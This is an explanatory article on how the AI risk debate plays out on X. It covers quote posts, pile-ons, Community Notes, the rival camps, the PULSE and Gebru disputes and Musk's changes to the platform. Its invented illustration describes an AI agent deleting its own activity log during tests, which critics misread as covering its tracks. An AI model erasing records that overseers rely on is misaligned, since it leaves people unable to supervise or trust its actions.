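# The AI risk debate on X (formerly Twitter): influencers, pile-ons and polarization

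## How arguments about AI happen on X, and who takes part

The AI risk debate on X (called Twitter until July 2023) is an ongoing public argument about whether artificial intelligence endangers people, how badly, and what to do about it. It started among researchers in the late 2010s. Investors, executives, journalists, campaigners and eventually White House officials joined in after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of them fear an existential risk (often "x-risk"), meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Others care more about harm that AI already does, or about what people stand to lose if AI arrives too slowly. A common complaint about X is that it rewards tribal framing over careful argument.

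### A small audience with influence

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026, 18% said they ever use X, down from 21% a year earlier. By comparison, 84% said they use YouTube. X's users skew young (31% of adults under 30 use it, compared with 7% of those 65 and over) and male, but use differs very little by party. Threads, Meta's rival service, had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026, compared with 125 million for X, according to Similarweb figures in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026).

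The AI industry stayed on the platform after Musk bought it in October 2022. Researchers had built their networks there long before, and they still use X to announce models, papers, new jobs and resignations, often before the press reports them. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, he announced it in a thread on X, and news coverage followed. Executives have also joined or returned. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg revived one he had barely used since 2009. Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull* (2026) attributes the platform's appeal to such people to an audience that moves headlines, markets and policy. Journalists are a large part of that audience. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) argues that X is a good place to observe how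 they shape the story of AI, because they use it both for work and to air opinions.

More than half of UK universities no longer actively use X, according to research by the communications consultant Andy Tattersall, reported in Times Higher Education's *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?* (2026). Many academics moved to Bluesky or LinkedIn, although a plagiarism row brought some back in the summer of 2026. So the people arguing about AI on X are a poor sample of those who study it, and probably a worse sample of those who study its social effects.

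### From a post to a pile-on

The basic unit of X is the post, a short public message that others can like, answer or pass on. Authors who need more room link several posts into a thread. A reply appears below the post it answers. A repost shares someone else's post unchanged with the user's own followers, and a quote post adds the user's comment above it. Engagement means the likes, replies, reposts, quote posts and clicks a post receives.

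Readers see these arguments in one of two feeds. The Following feed shows only posts from accounts they have chosen. In the default feed, For You, software chooses and orders the posts, and X says it adds some from accounts the reader does not follow, based partly on how popular they are. A blue checkmark once meant that Twitter had judged an account to be authentic and notable. X began phasing out that system in April 2023, and the mark now means that the account holder pays for a subscription. The European Commission ruled in December 2025 that this misled users, and X is appealing. X also gives priority to subscribers' replies, and more expensive subscriptions give them higher priority.

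In an invented example, Ana, a researcher with 3,000 followers, opens a thread by reporting that an AI agent deleted its own activity log in 4 of 50 test runs. Her next post explains that the agent had instructions to free disk space and that the log was the largest file. She ends the thread by calling the result a modest warning for anyone who relies on logs to supervise AI.

A man with 200,000 followers who thinks such worries are silly quotes only the opening post and adds, "Doomers discover that computers delete files." His followers see the joke above one sentence of Ana's. They would have to click through to find the post that mentions the disk space, and few will. Meanwhile, a campaigner on Ana's own side quotes the same sentence as proof that AI is covering its tracks. Both leave out the disk space, which readers need to know about to judge how much the result means.

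Ana can answer, but X's design makes it hard to do so effectively. X's *How to Repost* explains that replies to a quote post don't automatically include the original author, so hundreds of strangers may discuss her without her knowing. If she posts a correction under her own thread, it reaches those who open the thread. If she quotes the man back, she shows his joke to her own followers. She wrote for perhaps fifty people who know how agent tests work, but by evening the For You feed has shown the exchange to people who follow neither her nor the man, and some of them send her their opinions. A pile-on is a large number of hostile replies and quote posts aimed at one person in a short time. Aine Mahon, an education scholar at University College Dublin, describes the setting to Times Higher Education with danah boyd's term "context collapse", meaning that colleagues, journalists, trolls and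 institutions all meet in one feed. Mahon thinks this leads people to defend themselves and manage their reputations more than to share thinking they might revise.

Quote posts, which Twitter introduced in April 2015, seem to have become more critical over time. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) compared political quote posts with replies and found more agreement in the quotes. Among messages with swear words, 58% of the quotes were insults, compared with 66% of the replies. The paper also noted that quote posts are far more visible than replies. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024), people who quoted Elon Musk or President Biden almost never reposted them, which suggests that quoting had become a way to object. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) analyzed more than 85,300 conversations. In those with at least one toxic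 message, toxicity rose with the number of people taking part, and the rest of the conversation tended to follow the tone of the first reply to a toxic message. None of these studies looked specifically at arguments about AI.

The view count under Ana's post will look enormous, but it measures how many times the post was displayed on a screen, which can exceed the number of people who saw it. X's *About view counts* says that someone who sees a post on both the web and a phone may be counted twice, and that authors add to the total by looking at their own posts.

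The man who quoted her may also earn money. Under the *Original Content Rewards Program*, which X began rolling out on September 8, 2026, X pays creators according to how many paying subscribers see their posts in the home feed. X excludes copied material but welcomes commentary, so a quote post with a real comment seems to qualify. To join, a creator needs 500,000 displays to verified users in 90 days, and displays of replies do not count. A critic who wants to join therefore has a reason to quote Ana instead of answering her. The previous scheme, *Creator Revenue Sharing*, had a higher threshold of five million displays in three months.

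X's main remedy for misleading posts is Community Notes. Volunteers propose a note that adds context, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it only if enough raters "from different points of view" find it helpful. The software infers raters' points of view from their ratings of earlier notes. Requiring agreement across viewpoints, rather than a simple majority, makes it harder for one camp to vote its own notes through, but it also makes published notes rare and slow to appear. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined 1.8 million notes and found that 11.5% reached agreement on publication, on average 65.7 hours after the post, by which time Ana's pile-on would be over.

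When a note does appear, reposts fall by nearly half, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A post with a helpful note is also ineligible for payment. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a displayed note with users whose posts had notes proposed but never displayed, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts. In Ana's case there might be nothing to correct. Her critic made a joke and left something out, and raters can mark a note as unnecessary if they consider the post an opinion.

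### The camps

Six groups do most of the arguing. AI safety advocates believe that AI more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction, and that preventing this should come before other aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the best known of them on X. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also belongs to this group. Their demands range from more research to a complete halt to AI development.

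AI ethics researchers argue that AI already does serious harm through bias, surveillance and exploited labour, and that the companies responsible should answer for it now. Prominent members of this camp include Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Many in this camp see talk of extinction as a distraction that benefits the industry.

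Accelerationists, or e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism"), think AI will bring such large gains in health, wealth and knowledge that delay and heavy regulation are themselves the danger. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money in AI companies, argues this, as does Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a chip start-up, under the name "Beff Jezos". In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan says the movement is willing to see AI replace humanity if intelligence advances. Some accelerationists have written similar things, but it would be unfair to attribute that view to everyone who wants fewer rules.

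Staff of AI companies commonly believe that very powerful AI is close and dangerous, and that careful developers can make it safe and should build it first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, post under their own names, while "roon", who has worked at OpenAI, runs the best-known pseudonymous account. Employees' pay and shares depend on the industry, but Coxon's resignation showed that not all of them agree with their employers.

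Open-source advocates want anyone to be able to download, inspect and alter AI models, because they think concentrating power in a few closed companies is the larger risk. They include Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta and has argued the case for years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the same case in his first post on X, an open letter that Microsoft and Meta also signed. Nvidia benefits from open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

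Sceptics of rapid progress say that today's language models lack essential parts of intelligence, such as reliable causal reasoning, and that claims of imminent human-level AI mislead the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are usually named as examples.

These groups overlap, and LeCun, for example, could go in three of them. *AI discourse analyzed* used software to sort about 740 accounts into five clusters based on their posts, and those clusters divide people somewhat differently from the groups here.

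### A debate with three sides

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the confusion to the debate having roughly three sides rather than two. On most questions, two of them unite against the third. One side fears AI, another promotes it, and the third thinks its abilities are oversold and worries about what powerful humans will do with it. On three of the post's questions, the sides line up as follows.

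| Question | Those who fear AI | Those who promote AI | Those who think it oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should extinction be a main worry today? | Yes | No | No |
| Could AI match people at most mental work within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |

The post's example is the Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, held on stage in Toronto in June 2023. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, argued that it does. LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't, but their arguments were hard to reconcile. LeCun saw AI as beneficial and its problems as solvable engineering ones, while Mitchell doubted that it could threaten humanity's existence any time soon and pointed to disinformation and lost jobs.

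Readers of the post objected that people don't fall into such neat groups. Bengio, for example, worries about both extinction and concentrated power, and the heads of the big AI laboratories don't fit anywhere in the table because they both fear AI and promote it. The author largely agreed, and conceded that the scheme describes positions better than people. The "oversold" group is especially loose, since the post puts Gebru, who is concerned about large technology companies, together with commentators concerned about China.

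A more awkward objection is that the promoters may not believe in the technology as much as their slogans imply. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argues that most so-called optimists are sceptics about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They expect another round of Silicon Valley products, which they generally like. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly argues that the wider public is calmer than Yudkowsky mainly because people doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. If so, the "Yes" for promoters in the table's last row should often be "No", and much of the quarrel over danger is a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

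Other writers divide the participants differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separates people who fear a distant doom, people alarmed by present harm, and people who talk about competition and national security. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts by their predictions. One doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, so the paper comes from one of the camps it describes.

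### Why few people answer to "doomer"

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Kaplan, who did fieldwork among safety advocates in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard any of them call themselves doomers. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "basically a group signifier": people who use it show that they side with e/acc and let their targets know which group they have been put in. The label also carries low status. In a 2026 interview that Qureshi summarizes, a writer who covers Silicon Valley says people there use it as shorthand for a passive pessimist who distrusts technology.

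Another objection to "doomer" is that it is inaccurate. It covers both people who think extinction is likely enough to take precautions against, including heads of AI companies, and people like Yudkowsky who expect it unless someone stops AI development. Yglesias points out that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". *Some reasons to not say doomer* recounts assuming that the word meant a probability of doom above about 80%, then asking around at a party and finding that others used different thresholds. The post also warns that a label turns a forecast, which should change with the evidence, into an identity, which is harder to change. People who still use the word reply that they need some name for those who expect catastrophe, and that "AI safety" now includes many who don't. That is a fair point, and no substitute has caught on.

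In December 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at Yudkowsky's institute, complained that discussions of x-risk on Twitter had become a matter of which tribe one belonged to. As an alternative to labels, he posted "AI views snapshots", a picture with a list of questions for people to fill in with their own answers and probabilities, and urged regular users to share their versions. The idea extends a habit already common in these circles, that of giving one's p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential disaster. A single figure omits details such as the period it covers and whether it assumes that governments act. Several answers give a fuller picture and let a person agree with one camp about timing and with another about regulation, but they take longer to read than a label such as "doomer". That label was still in use when David Sacks, the venture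 capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", a line that Garrison Lovely quotes in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

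## Disputes among AI researchers on Twitter, 2017 to 2022

AI researchers quarrelled on Twitter for several years before investors and officials joined in, often about race and sex in their own profession. At the 2017 meeting of the field's main conference, then called NIPS, Elon Musk made an anatomical joke about the acronym, as Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, led a petition for a new name, and the organizers switched to NeurIPS, but people on Twitter were still fighting about the change in December 2020. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also feuded publicly with Gary Marcus. By the end of 2020, researchers were judging AI systems by a single striking picture, reducing explanations of what had gone wrong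 to one sentence, and complaining to each other's employers.

### The PULSE dispute, June 2020

PULSE, an image model from Duke University, turns a blurred face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that another program, Nvidia's StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred original. Many different faces would match equally well, so PULSE can't recover the lost detail, and the result is an invented person.

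On June 19, 2020, a user called Bomze posted a version of PULSE that anyone could easily run. The next day another user fed it a blurred photo of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected many of the posts that followed. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, shared the picture and wrote that it "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI". On June 21 LeCun responded, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because the network had learned from mainly white faces, and that everyone would look African if it had learned from photos taken in Senegal.

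Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, answered that she was "sick of this framing" and that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias". She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had given on the subject. She also wrote that even during worldwide protests against racism, people would not listen to researchers from marginalized groups.

LeCun also said that engineers should worry about bias more than researchers, because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that she could not understand how the head of an industrial lab could overlook the example research sets for engineers (*What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)*, 2020). LeCun replied that he had never said or hinted that research played no role in setting norms.

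On June 22, LeCun posted a 17-part thread. He wrote that he had not meant that bias comes only from data, and he listed five causes of social bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He ended by urging everyone to discuss the substance in a "non-emotional and rational manner" and not to assume bad intent. Gebru replied that she had better things to do, and LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance.

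After that, much of the argument was about manners. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called LeCun's thread a lecture in which he asked Gebru nothing and told a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. His defenders thought he had been patient and that a mob was misrepresenting him. VentureBeat, whose columnist sided with Gebru, reported that on June 25 LeCun endorsed an anonymous user's complaint that social justice movements were making debate impossible. Later that day he told Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". She answered that it became the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalization.

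LeCun announced on June 28 that he was leaving Twitter, though he later returned. In his farewell, which Synced quotes in *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*, he asked people to stop attacking one another, and in particular to stop attacking Gebru.

### What LeCun and Gebru disagreed about

LeCun's first post explained why one model had failed. Gebru was objecting to a general claim that she had heard many times and thought he was repeating, that fixing the data fixes the problem. His wording allowed either reading, since "when data is biased" can mean "only when data is biased". Once he had listed five causes of bias, the two agreed that it has sources other than data. Gebru also believed that data matter, and had earlier proposed that developers document every dataset they use.

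They still disagreed about priorities. LeCun held that data were the main source of bias in modern systems, which learn from raw inputs instead of features that people design, and that the most efficient remedy was to balance the groups during training. Gebru argued in her tutorial that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", because it also depends on how people use the technology. In her view, a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone can still do harm if the police use it mostly on one group. When the computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that every learning algorithm has biases, LeCun replied that he meant "bias" in the everyday sense, not the technical assumptions that let an algorithm generalize.

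Experiments have since answered fairly well the narrower question of whether the data explained PULSE's behaviour. On the day of LeCun's first post, the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same blurred Obama and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points. In 2021, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues tested PULSE on dogs and cats in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. When the training pictures were 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of blurred cats into dogs and only 2% of blurred dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, it turned 98% of dogs into cats. So LeCun was right that the data determine which group the system favours.

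But the algorithm made the imbalance much worse, and Jalal and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose that four in five animals are dogs, and that a picture of a cat is at most twice as likely as a picture of a dog to produce any given blur. The odds of a dog are then at least 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one. A program that always picks the likelier animal will therefore never produce a cat, although a fifth of the animals are cats. Jalal and colleagues propose choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities instead. With the same training data, their method made about as many mistakes on dogs as on cats.

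*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods, including PULSE, on human faces. Training on racially skewed data made most of them less fair. One method went from the fairest to the least fair, while the random-choice method hardly changed. Even with balanced data, none was fair by the paper's statistical tests. LeCun's critics were therefore right that the choice of algorithm also matters.

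The PULSE team had already conceded the bias during the dispute. They wrote that it probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though other factors might contribute, and added a "model card" to their paper. Gebru had helped invent model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's limits.

### Gebru's dismissal from Google

In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and five co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a survey of known problems with large language models, the kind of AI later used in ChatGPT. The paper covered the prejudice such models absorb from the web, the energy they use, and the difficulty of checking such large sets of training data. Google was already using such models in its search engine. In late November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff.

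Gebru complained on Twitter of "censorship & intimidation", and on December 1 she sent two emails. In one she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. In the other she told members of an internal list for women at Google's AI laboratory to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results. The next day she tweeted, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies."

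Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, gave a different account in a staff email, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper was shared for review one day before its deadline instead of two weeks, that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had resigned when Google would not meet her conditions. Gebru denied resigning. She had said she would leave at a later date if Google refused. In the reply Simonite quotes, Google said her employment should end "faster than your email reflects" and cited her message to the list as conduct unfit for a manager. That is closer to a dismissal than to a resignation. Reviewers later accepted the paper for a conference on fairness in computing.

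By December 4 more than 1,400 people had signed an open letter in solidarity with Gebru, nearly 600 of them Google staff, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. By December 15 the protest had over 2,600 signatures from Google employees and 4,300 from others, according to MIT Technology Review's *I started crying*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised an investigation in a memo to staff. Gebru went through the memo in a Twitter thread and concluded that he was sorry for how things had played out but not for what Google had done to her. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor.

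Not all of Gebru's colleagues took her side. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided technical topics around her because they feared an argument about race or gender. Some who thought she had behaved badly still considered Google's response clumsy.

### Harassment of Gebru and her defenders

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, was already in another quarrel when he became one of Gebru's most persistent critics. In December 2020 he complained on Twitter that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after "ethics reviews", which he feared would bring in political bias. Anandkumar replied that the field should get rid of extremists like him and published a list of people who had liked his posts. Many on the list thought this was unfair, and Domingos said he was contacting her employer.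 She deleted the list, closed her account and apologized on her blog. GeekWire reported that she said she had left Twitter for her own safety and to spare her loved ones anxiety. Domingos's former department publicly criticized him for "belittling individuals" and for calling activists "deranged".

In a Quillette essay, *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), Domingos says that a mob tried to ruin his life and that its leader, whom he does not name, called him "a full on misogynist and racist" and asked NeurIPS to ban him. He advises others in his position to avoid insults but to mock their opponents "mercilessly" and goad them into overreaching. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought ethical review was "absolutely essential" but told GeekWire that it was hard to argue with what Domingos said about online attacks.

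On December 11, Domingos posted that Gebru had not been fired and had created "a toxic environment" at Google. She replied three times that day. In *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist after her Google*, Goforth (2021) calls the feud that followed largely one-sided, though Gebru once told Domingos to "go fuck yourself".

Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower who had once pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his old firm, went much further. He opened a Twitter account in January 2021 and posted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about Gebru's case. In *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*, Zoe Schiffer of The Verge also reported on what he did off Twitter. Lissack reported Bender to her university for research misconduct and told Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's old team, that she was "next". He posted a doctoral student's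 own account of her mental illness, and later called doing so an error. He also sent a warning to a woman who had been collecting screenshots of his posts, and emailed her husband. When asked about those messages, he said she had organized a campaign to ban him and "it had to stop". He told Goforth he had only wanted to show that Gebru's paper was advocacy and not sound science. Twitter suspended him on February 1 and reinstated him eight days later.

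Anonymous accounts were more openly racist. Some told Gebru to "go back to Africa". Two claimed to belong to Google employees from minority groups, but a Google spokesperson told Schiffer that neither person worked there. Domingos reposted one account's screenshots of insults about Gebru. When Bender reported that account as a fake, Domingos accused her of attacking a "Latinx LGBTQ" employee for daring to criticize Gebru. Nobody has established who ran these accounts. Some people suspected Domingos of creating one, which he denied.

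Gebru blamed Dean for staying silent while people tagged him in the abuse. On March 1, Dean wrote on Twitter that Google had no connection to Lissack and that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want to hear from him.

### The first quarrels over longtermism

In 2016 Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" and that she worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". By 2022 she was arguing with effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways to do the most good. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. Extinction would prevent every later life, so longtermists tend to give great weight to even a small risk of it, including the risk from AI.

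In January 2022, after an exchange about people who compared sentient AI to people with disabilities, Gebru posted a thread against longtermism and the AI safety field. She quoted an essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres. Critics like her objected that calculations about vast future populations can make the suffering of poor people today look negligible, and that the people making them are mostly white, male and well off.

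Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. One replied to Gebru on Twitter that of course people should work on technology's present harms too, and that the movement was full of people who cared about others. Some thought this conceded too much. They argued that present harms from AI are much smaller than global poverty, factory farming or the risk of extinction, and that a caring person uses calculation to decide where to help. Others complained that critics were attacking a caricature, since few longtermists would give up lifting a billion people out of poverty for a minuscule cut in extinction risk. They added that the case for AI safety holds even if only people alive today count, but that depends on how likely a catastrophe is within those people's lifetimes, which the two sides also disputed.

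Some on the movement's forum wanted better relations. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* called researchers like Gebru natural allies who deserved support, while noting that she had recently tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* said it was "farcical" to equate using technology to enhance human beings with eugenics, but conceded that the movement had too few women and people of colour and that some proposals for a safer future could worsen inequality.

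Gebru then made her case to a wider audience in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that effective altruism was now driving the AI research agenda and, in the name of safety, creating a race to build harmful systems.

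## Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and its effects on the debate

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, about a month before Gebru's Wired essay appeared. Within days he announced that anyone could buy the blue checkmark for $8 a month, and on November 4 he laid off half the staff, about 3,500 people, as The Hill reported. Company announcements, published code and researchers' counts document many of the changes that followed. The most serious accusation, that Musk has the ranking software favour him and his opinions, is harder to settle because outsiders can't observe the software running.

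### The dismissal of Twitter's ethics researchers

About a week after Musk took charge, layoffs had left only one member of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group, which looked for bias in the company's own software. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had launched a public contest for finding bias in an algorithm, which Gizmodo describes as the first of its kind. The group had guessed that layoffs were coming, and three weeks before the takeover it published a study of bias in content moderation without waiting for peer review. Several more papers soon followed. "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists," a former member told Wired, in an interview that Business Insider quotes.

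Chowdhury thought people mistook such teams' scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda," according to remarks the Berkman Klein Center (2023) published. Musk had complained that Twitter's algorithm was too secretive. Futurism's *Shooting Feet* pointed out that the group had been working on that problem, and that former members said they had also been studying political bias.

Other companies were making similar cuts. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team and that Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. Microsoft said hundreds of people elsewhere in the company still worked on AI ethics. At Twitter, the cuts removed the employees best placed to test complaints about the feed and publish what they found.

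### Checkmarks, payments and links

Musk defended paid verification as the end of a "lords & peasants system" in which Twitter decided who mattered. In the first months, though, a purchased checkmark seems to have done little for a post's reach. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data from February 2023 to compare what the same people would see at the same time in Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds. The main comparison covered 376 US users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Accounts with a purchased checkmark did no better in the ranked feed than accounts without one. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) had already found that contentious accounts drew more engagement after Musk bought Twitter, with no extra gain for those that had a checkmark.

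Established news organizations were among the accounts that lost the most reach in the ranked feed. The Associated Press reached 52 of the 376 people in the chronological feed but only 12 in the ranked one, and The New York Times fell from 56 to 23. Accounts that posted more material likely to stir up conflict gained reach. A language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's for 200 of them.

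In July 2023 the company began sharing advertising revenue with popular subscribers. It at first based payments on the ads shown among the replies to their posts, so users could earn more by starting arguments. X has since changed the formula. Efstratiou and colleagues worry that payments strengthen the incentive to provoke, though their data predate the payments.

Posts with links also reach fewer people. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election, and compared view counts after allowing for each author's popularity. Posts that linked to other websites had about an eighth of the typical visibility of other posts in the Ukraine data and about a quarter in the election data, regardless of the site's politics or reliability. The cause may be a deliberate rule against links, or software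 that learns to keep people on the platform and so demotes posts that lead them away. Musk endorsed the result in November 2024, when he advised users to describe a page in the main post and put the link in a reply, which he said would stop "lazy linking".

Many arguments about AI concern a paper, a court filing or a system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and risks). An author who follows Musk's advice puts this evidence in a reply, where readers can easily miss it.

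### Higher charges for data

Researchers used to collect posts for free through Twitter's API, which lets other programs request data. The company began to charge for it in early 2023, and Wired reported that packages for large users would start at $42,000 a month. Galeazzi and colleagues date the restriction of academic access to June 2023, and had to rely on two datasets that others had already collected. Much of the best evidence about the platform therefore comes from before the restriction, or from researchers who bought or scraped data.

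The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its misleading checkmark, its poor archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to fix violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In September the US government backed X's appeal, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

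### The case for Musk's changes

Musk's supporters saw the purchase as a victory for free speech. They believed Twitter's old managers had enforced one side's idea of acceptable opinion. Musk readmitted people those managers had banned, and said that internal documents, the "Twitter Files", showed the company had held back conservative posts. The old bans mostly concerned politics, Covid and abuse, so lifting them probably changed less for people arguing about AI than for people arguing about elections.

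Galeazzi and colleagues found no systematic penalty on any viewpoint or community, which counts against the claim that Musk's X suppresses opinions he dislikes. But some individuals fared very differently. Adjusted for popularity, Donald Trump's posts had about four times the typical visibility of Kamala Harris's. Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained reach in the ranked feed. After they accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Musk, this advantage disappeared, though left-leaning accounts still lost some reach. The ranked feed also favoured right-leaning politicians before Musk bought Twitter, according to an earlier study of about two million users by Twitter staff and academics.

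Musk published the ranking code on March 31, 2023, which large platforms rarely do. Anyone could then see what kinds of signals the software weighed, but not reproduce its choices, because Twitter left out the trained models and the data behind them. The code contained labels for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and for whether Musk had written a post. Efstratiou and colleagues think the labels were probably there for testing.

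### Who left and who stayed

Academics looking for an alternative to Twitter first turned to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed 7,542 academics who had joined public lists of Mastodon users. In November 2022, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but by October 2023 only 2,398 did. The researchers found 3,131 of the group on Twitter, and about 80% of those were still posting there after the year was over. People with large Twitter followings were more likely to give up on Mastodon, presumably because they had more to lose by leaving Twitter.

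Bluesky, which works much more like the old Twitter, did better. It grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) checked 276,431 academics on Twitter against Bluesky's accounts and found that 18% had joined by December 2024, as had 27% of those active on Twitter that year. The rate was 31.3% in the arts and humanities and 26.8% in the social sciences, but 15.7% in engineering and computer science. The US presidential election in November 2024 set off the largest wave.

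Posting about AI was one of the three strongest predictors of joining Bluesky, along with posting about Twitter itself and about affirmative action, even after the researchers controlled for academic field and how much people posted. They recorded what people posted about but not their opinions, so the results can't show that critics of AI left while enthusiasts stayed. Some well-known AI ethics researchers did move. Gebru's institute set up its own Mastodon server, and Chowdhury changed her display name on Twitter to her Bluesky address. Company staff, safety advocates and accelerationists largely stayed, judging by their best-known accounts, though nobody seems to have counted departures by camp.

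A rough calculation suggests that moves to Bluesky had a limited effect on the mix of academic voices on X. If X had started with 1,000 academics in the arts and humanities and 1,000 in engineering and computer science, 687 of the first group and 843 of the second would remain even if everyone who joined Bluesky had left X. That is about four humanists for every five engineers. By early 2025, only 18.6% of those who joined Bluesky had actually deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined. Those who joined were also less likely to have gone quiet on X.

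Still, the effect on what people read may be larger than these figures imply. Academics who joined Bluesky had more followers and posted more than those who didn't, so any cut in their posting on X would remove more than an average share of what people read there. They also moved in groups, as an academic's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact doing so, then fell back within a week. A close circle of researchers can therefore move much of its conversation elsewhere with little effect on a neighbouring circle. LeCun and Gebru could quarrel in 2020 because both were reading Twitter, but a critic who posts only on Bluesky gets no such reply from people who post only on X.

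### Musk's stake in the argument

Musk has been warning about AI on the platform for longer than most people now arguing about it there. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He helped found OpenAI the next year and left its board in 2018. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

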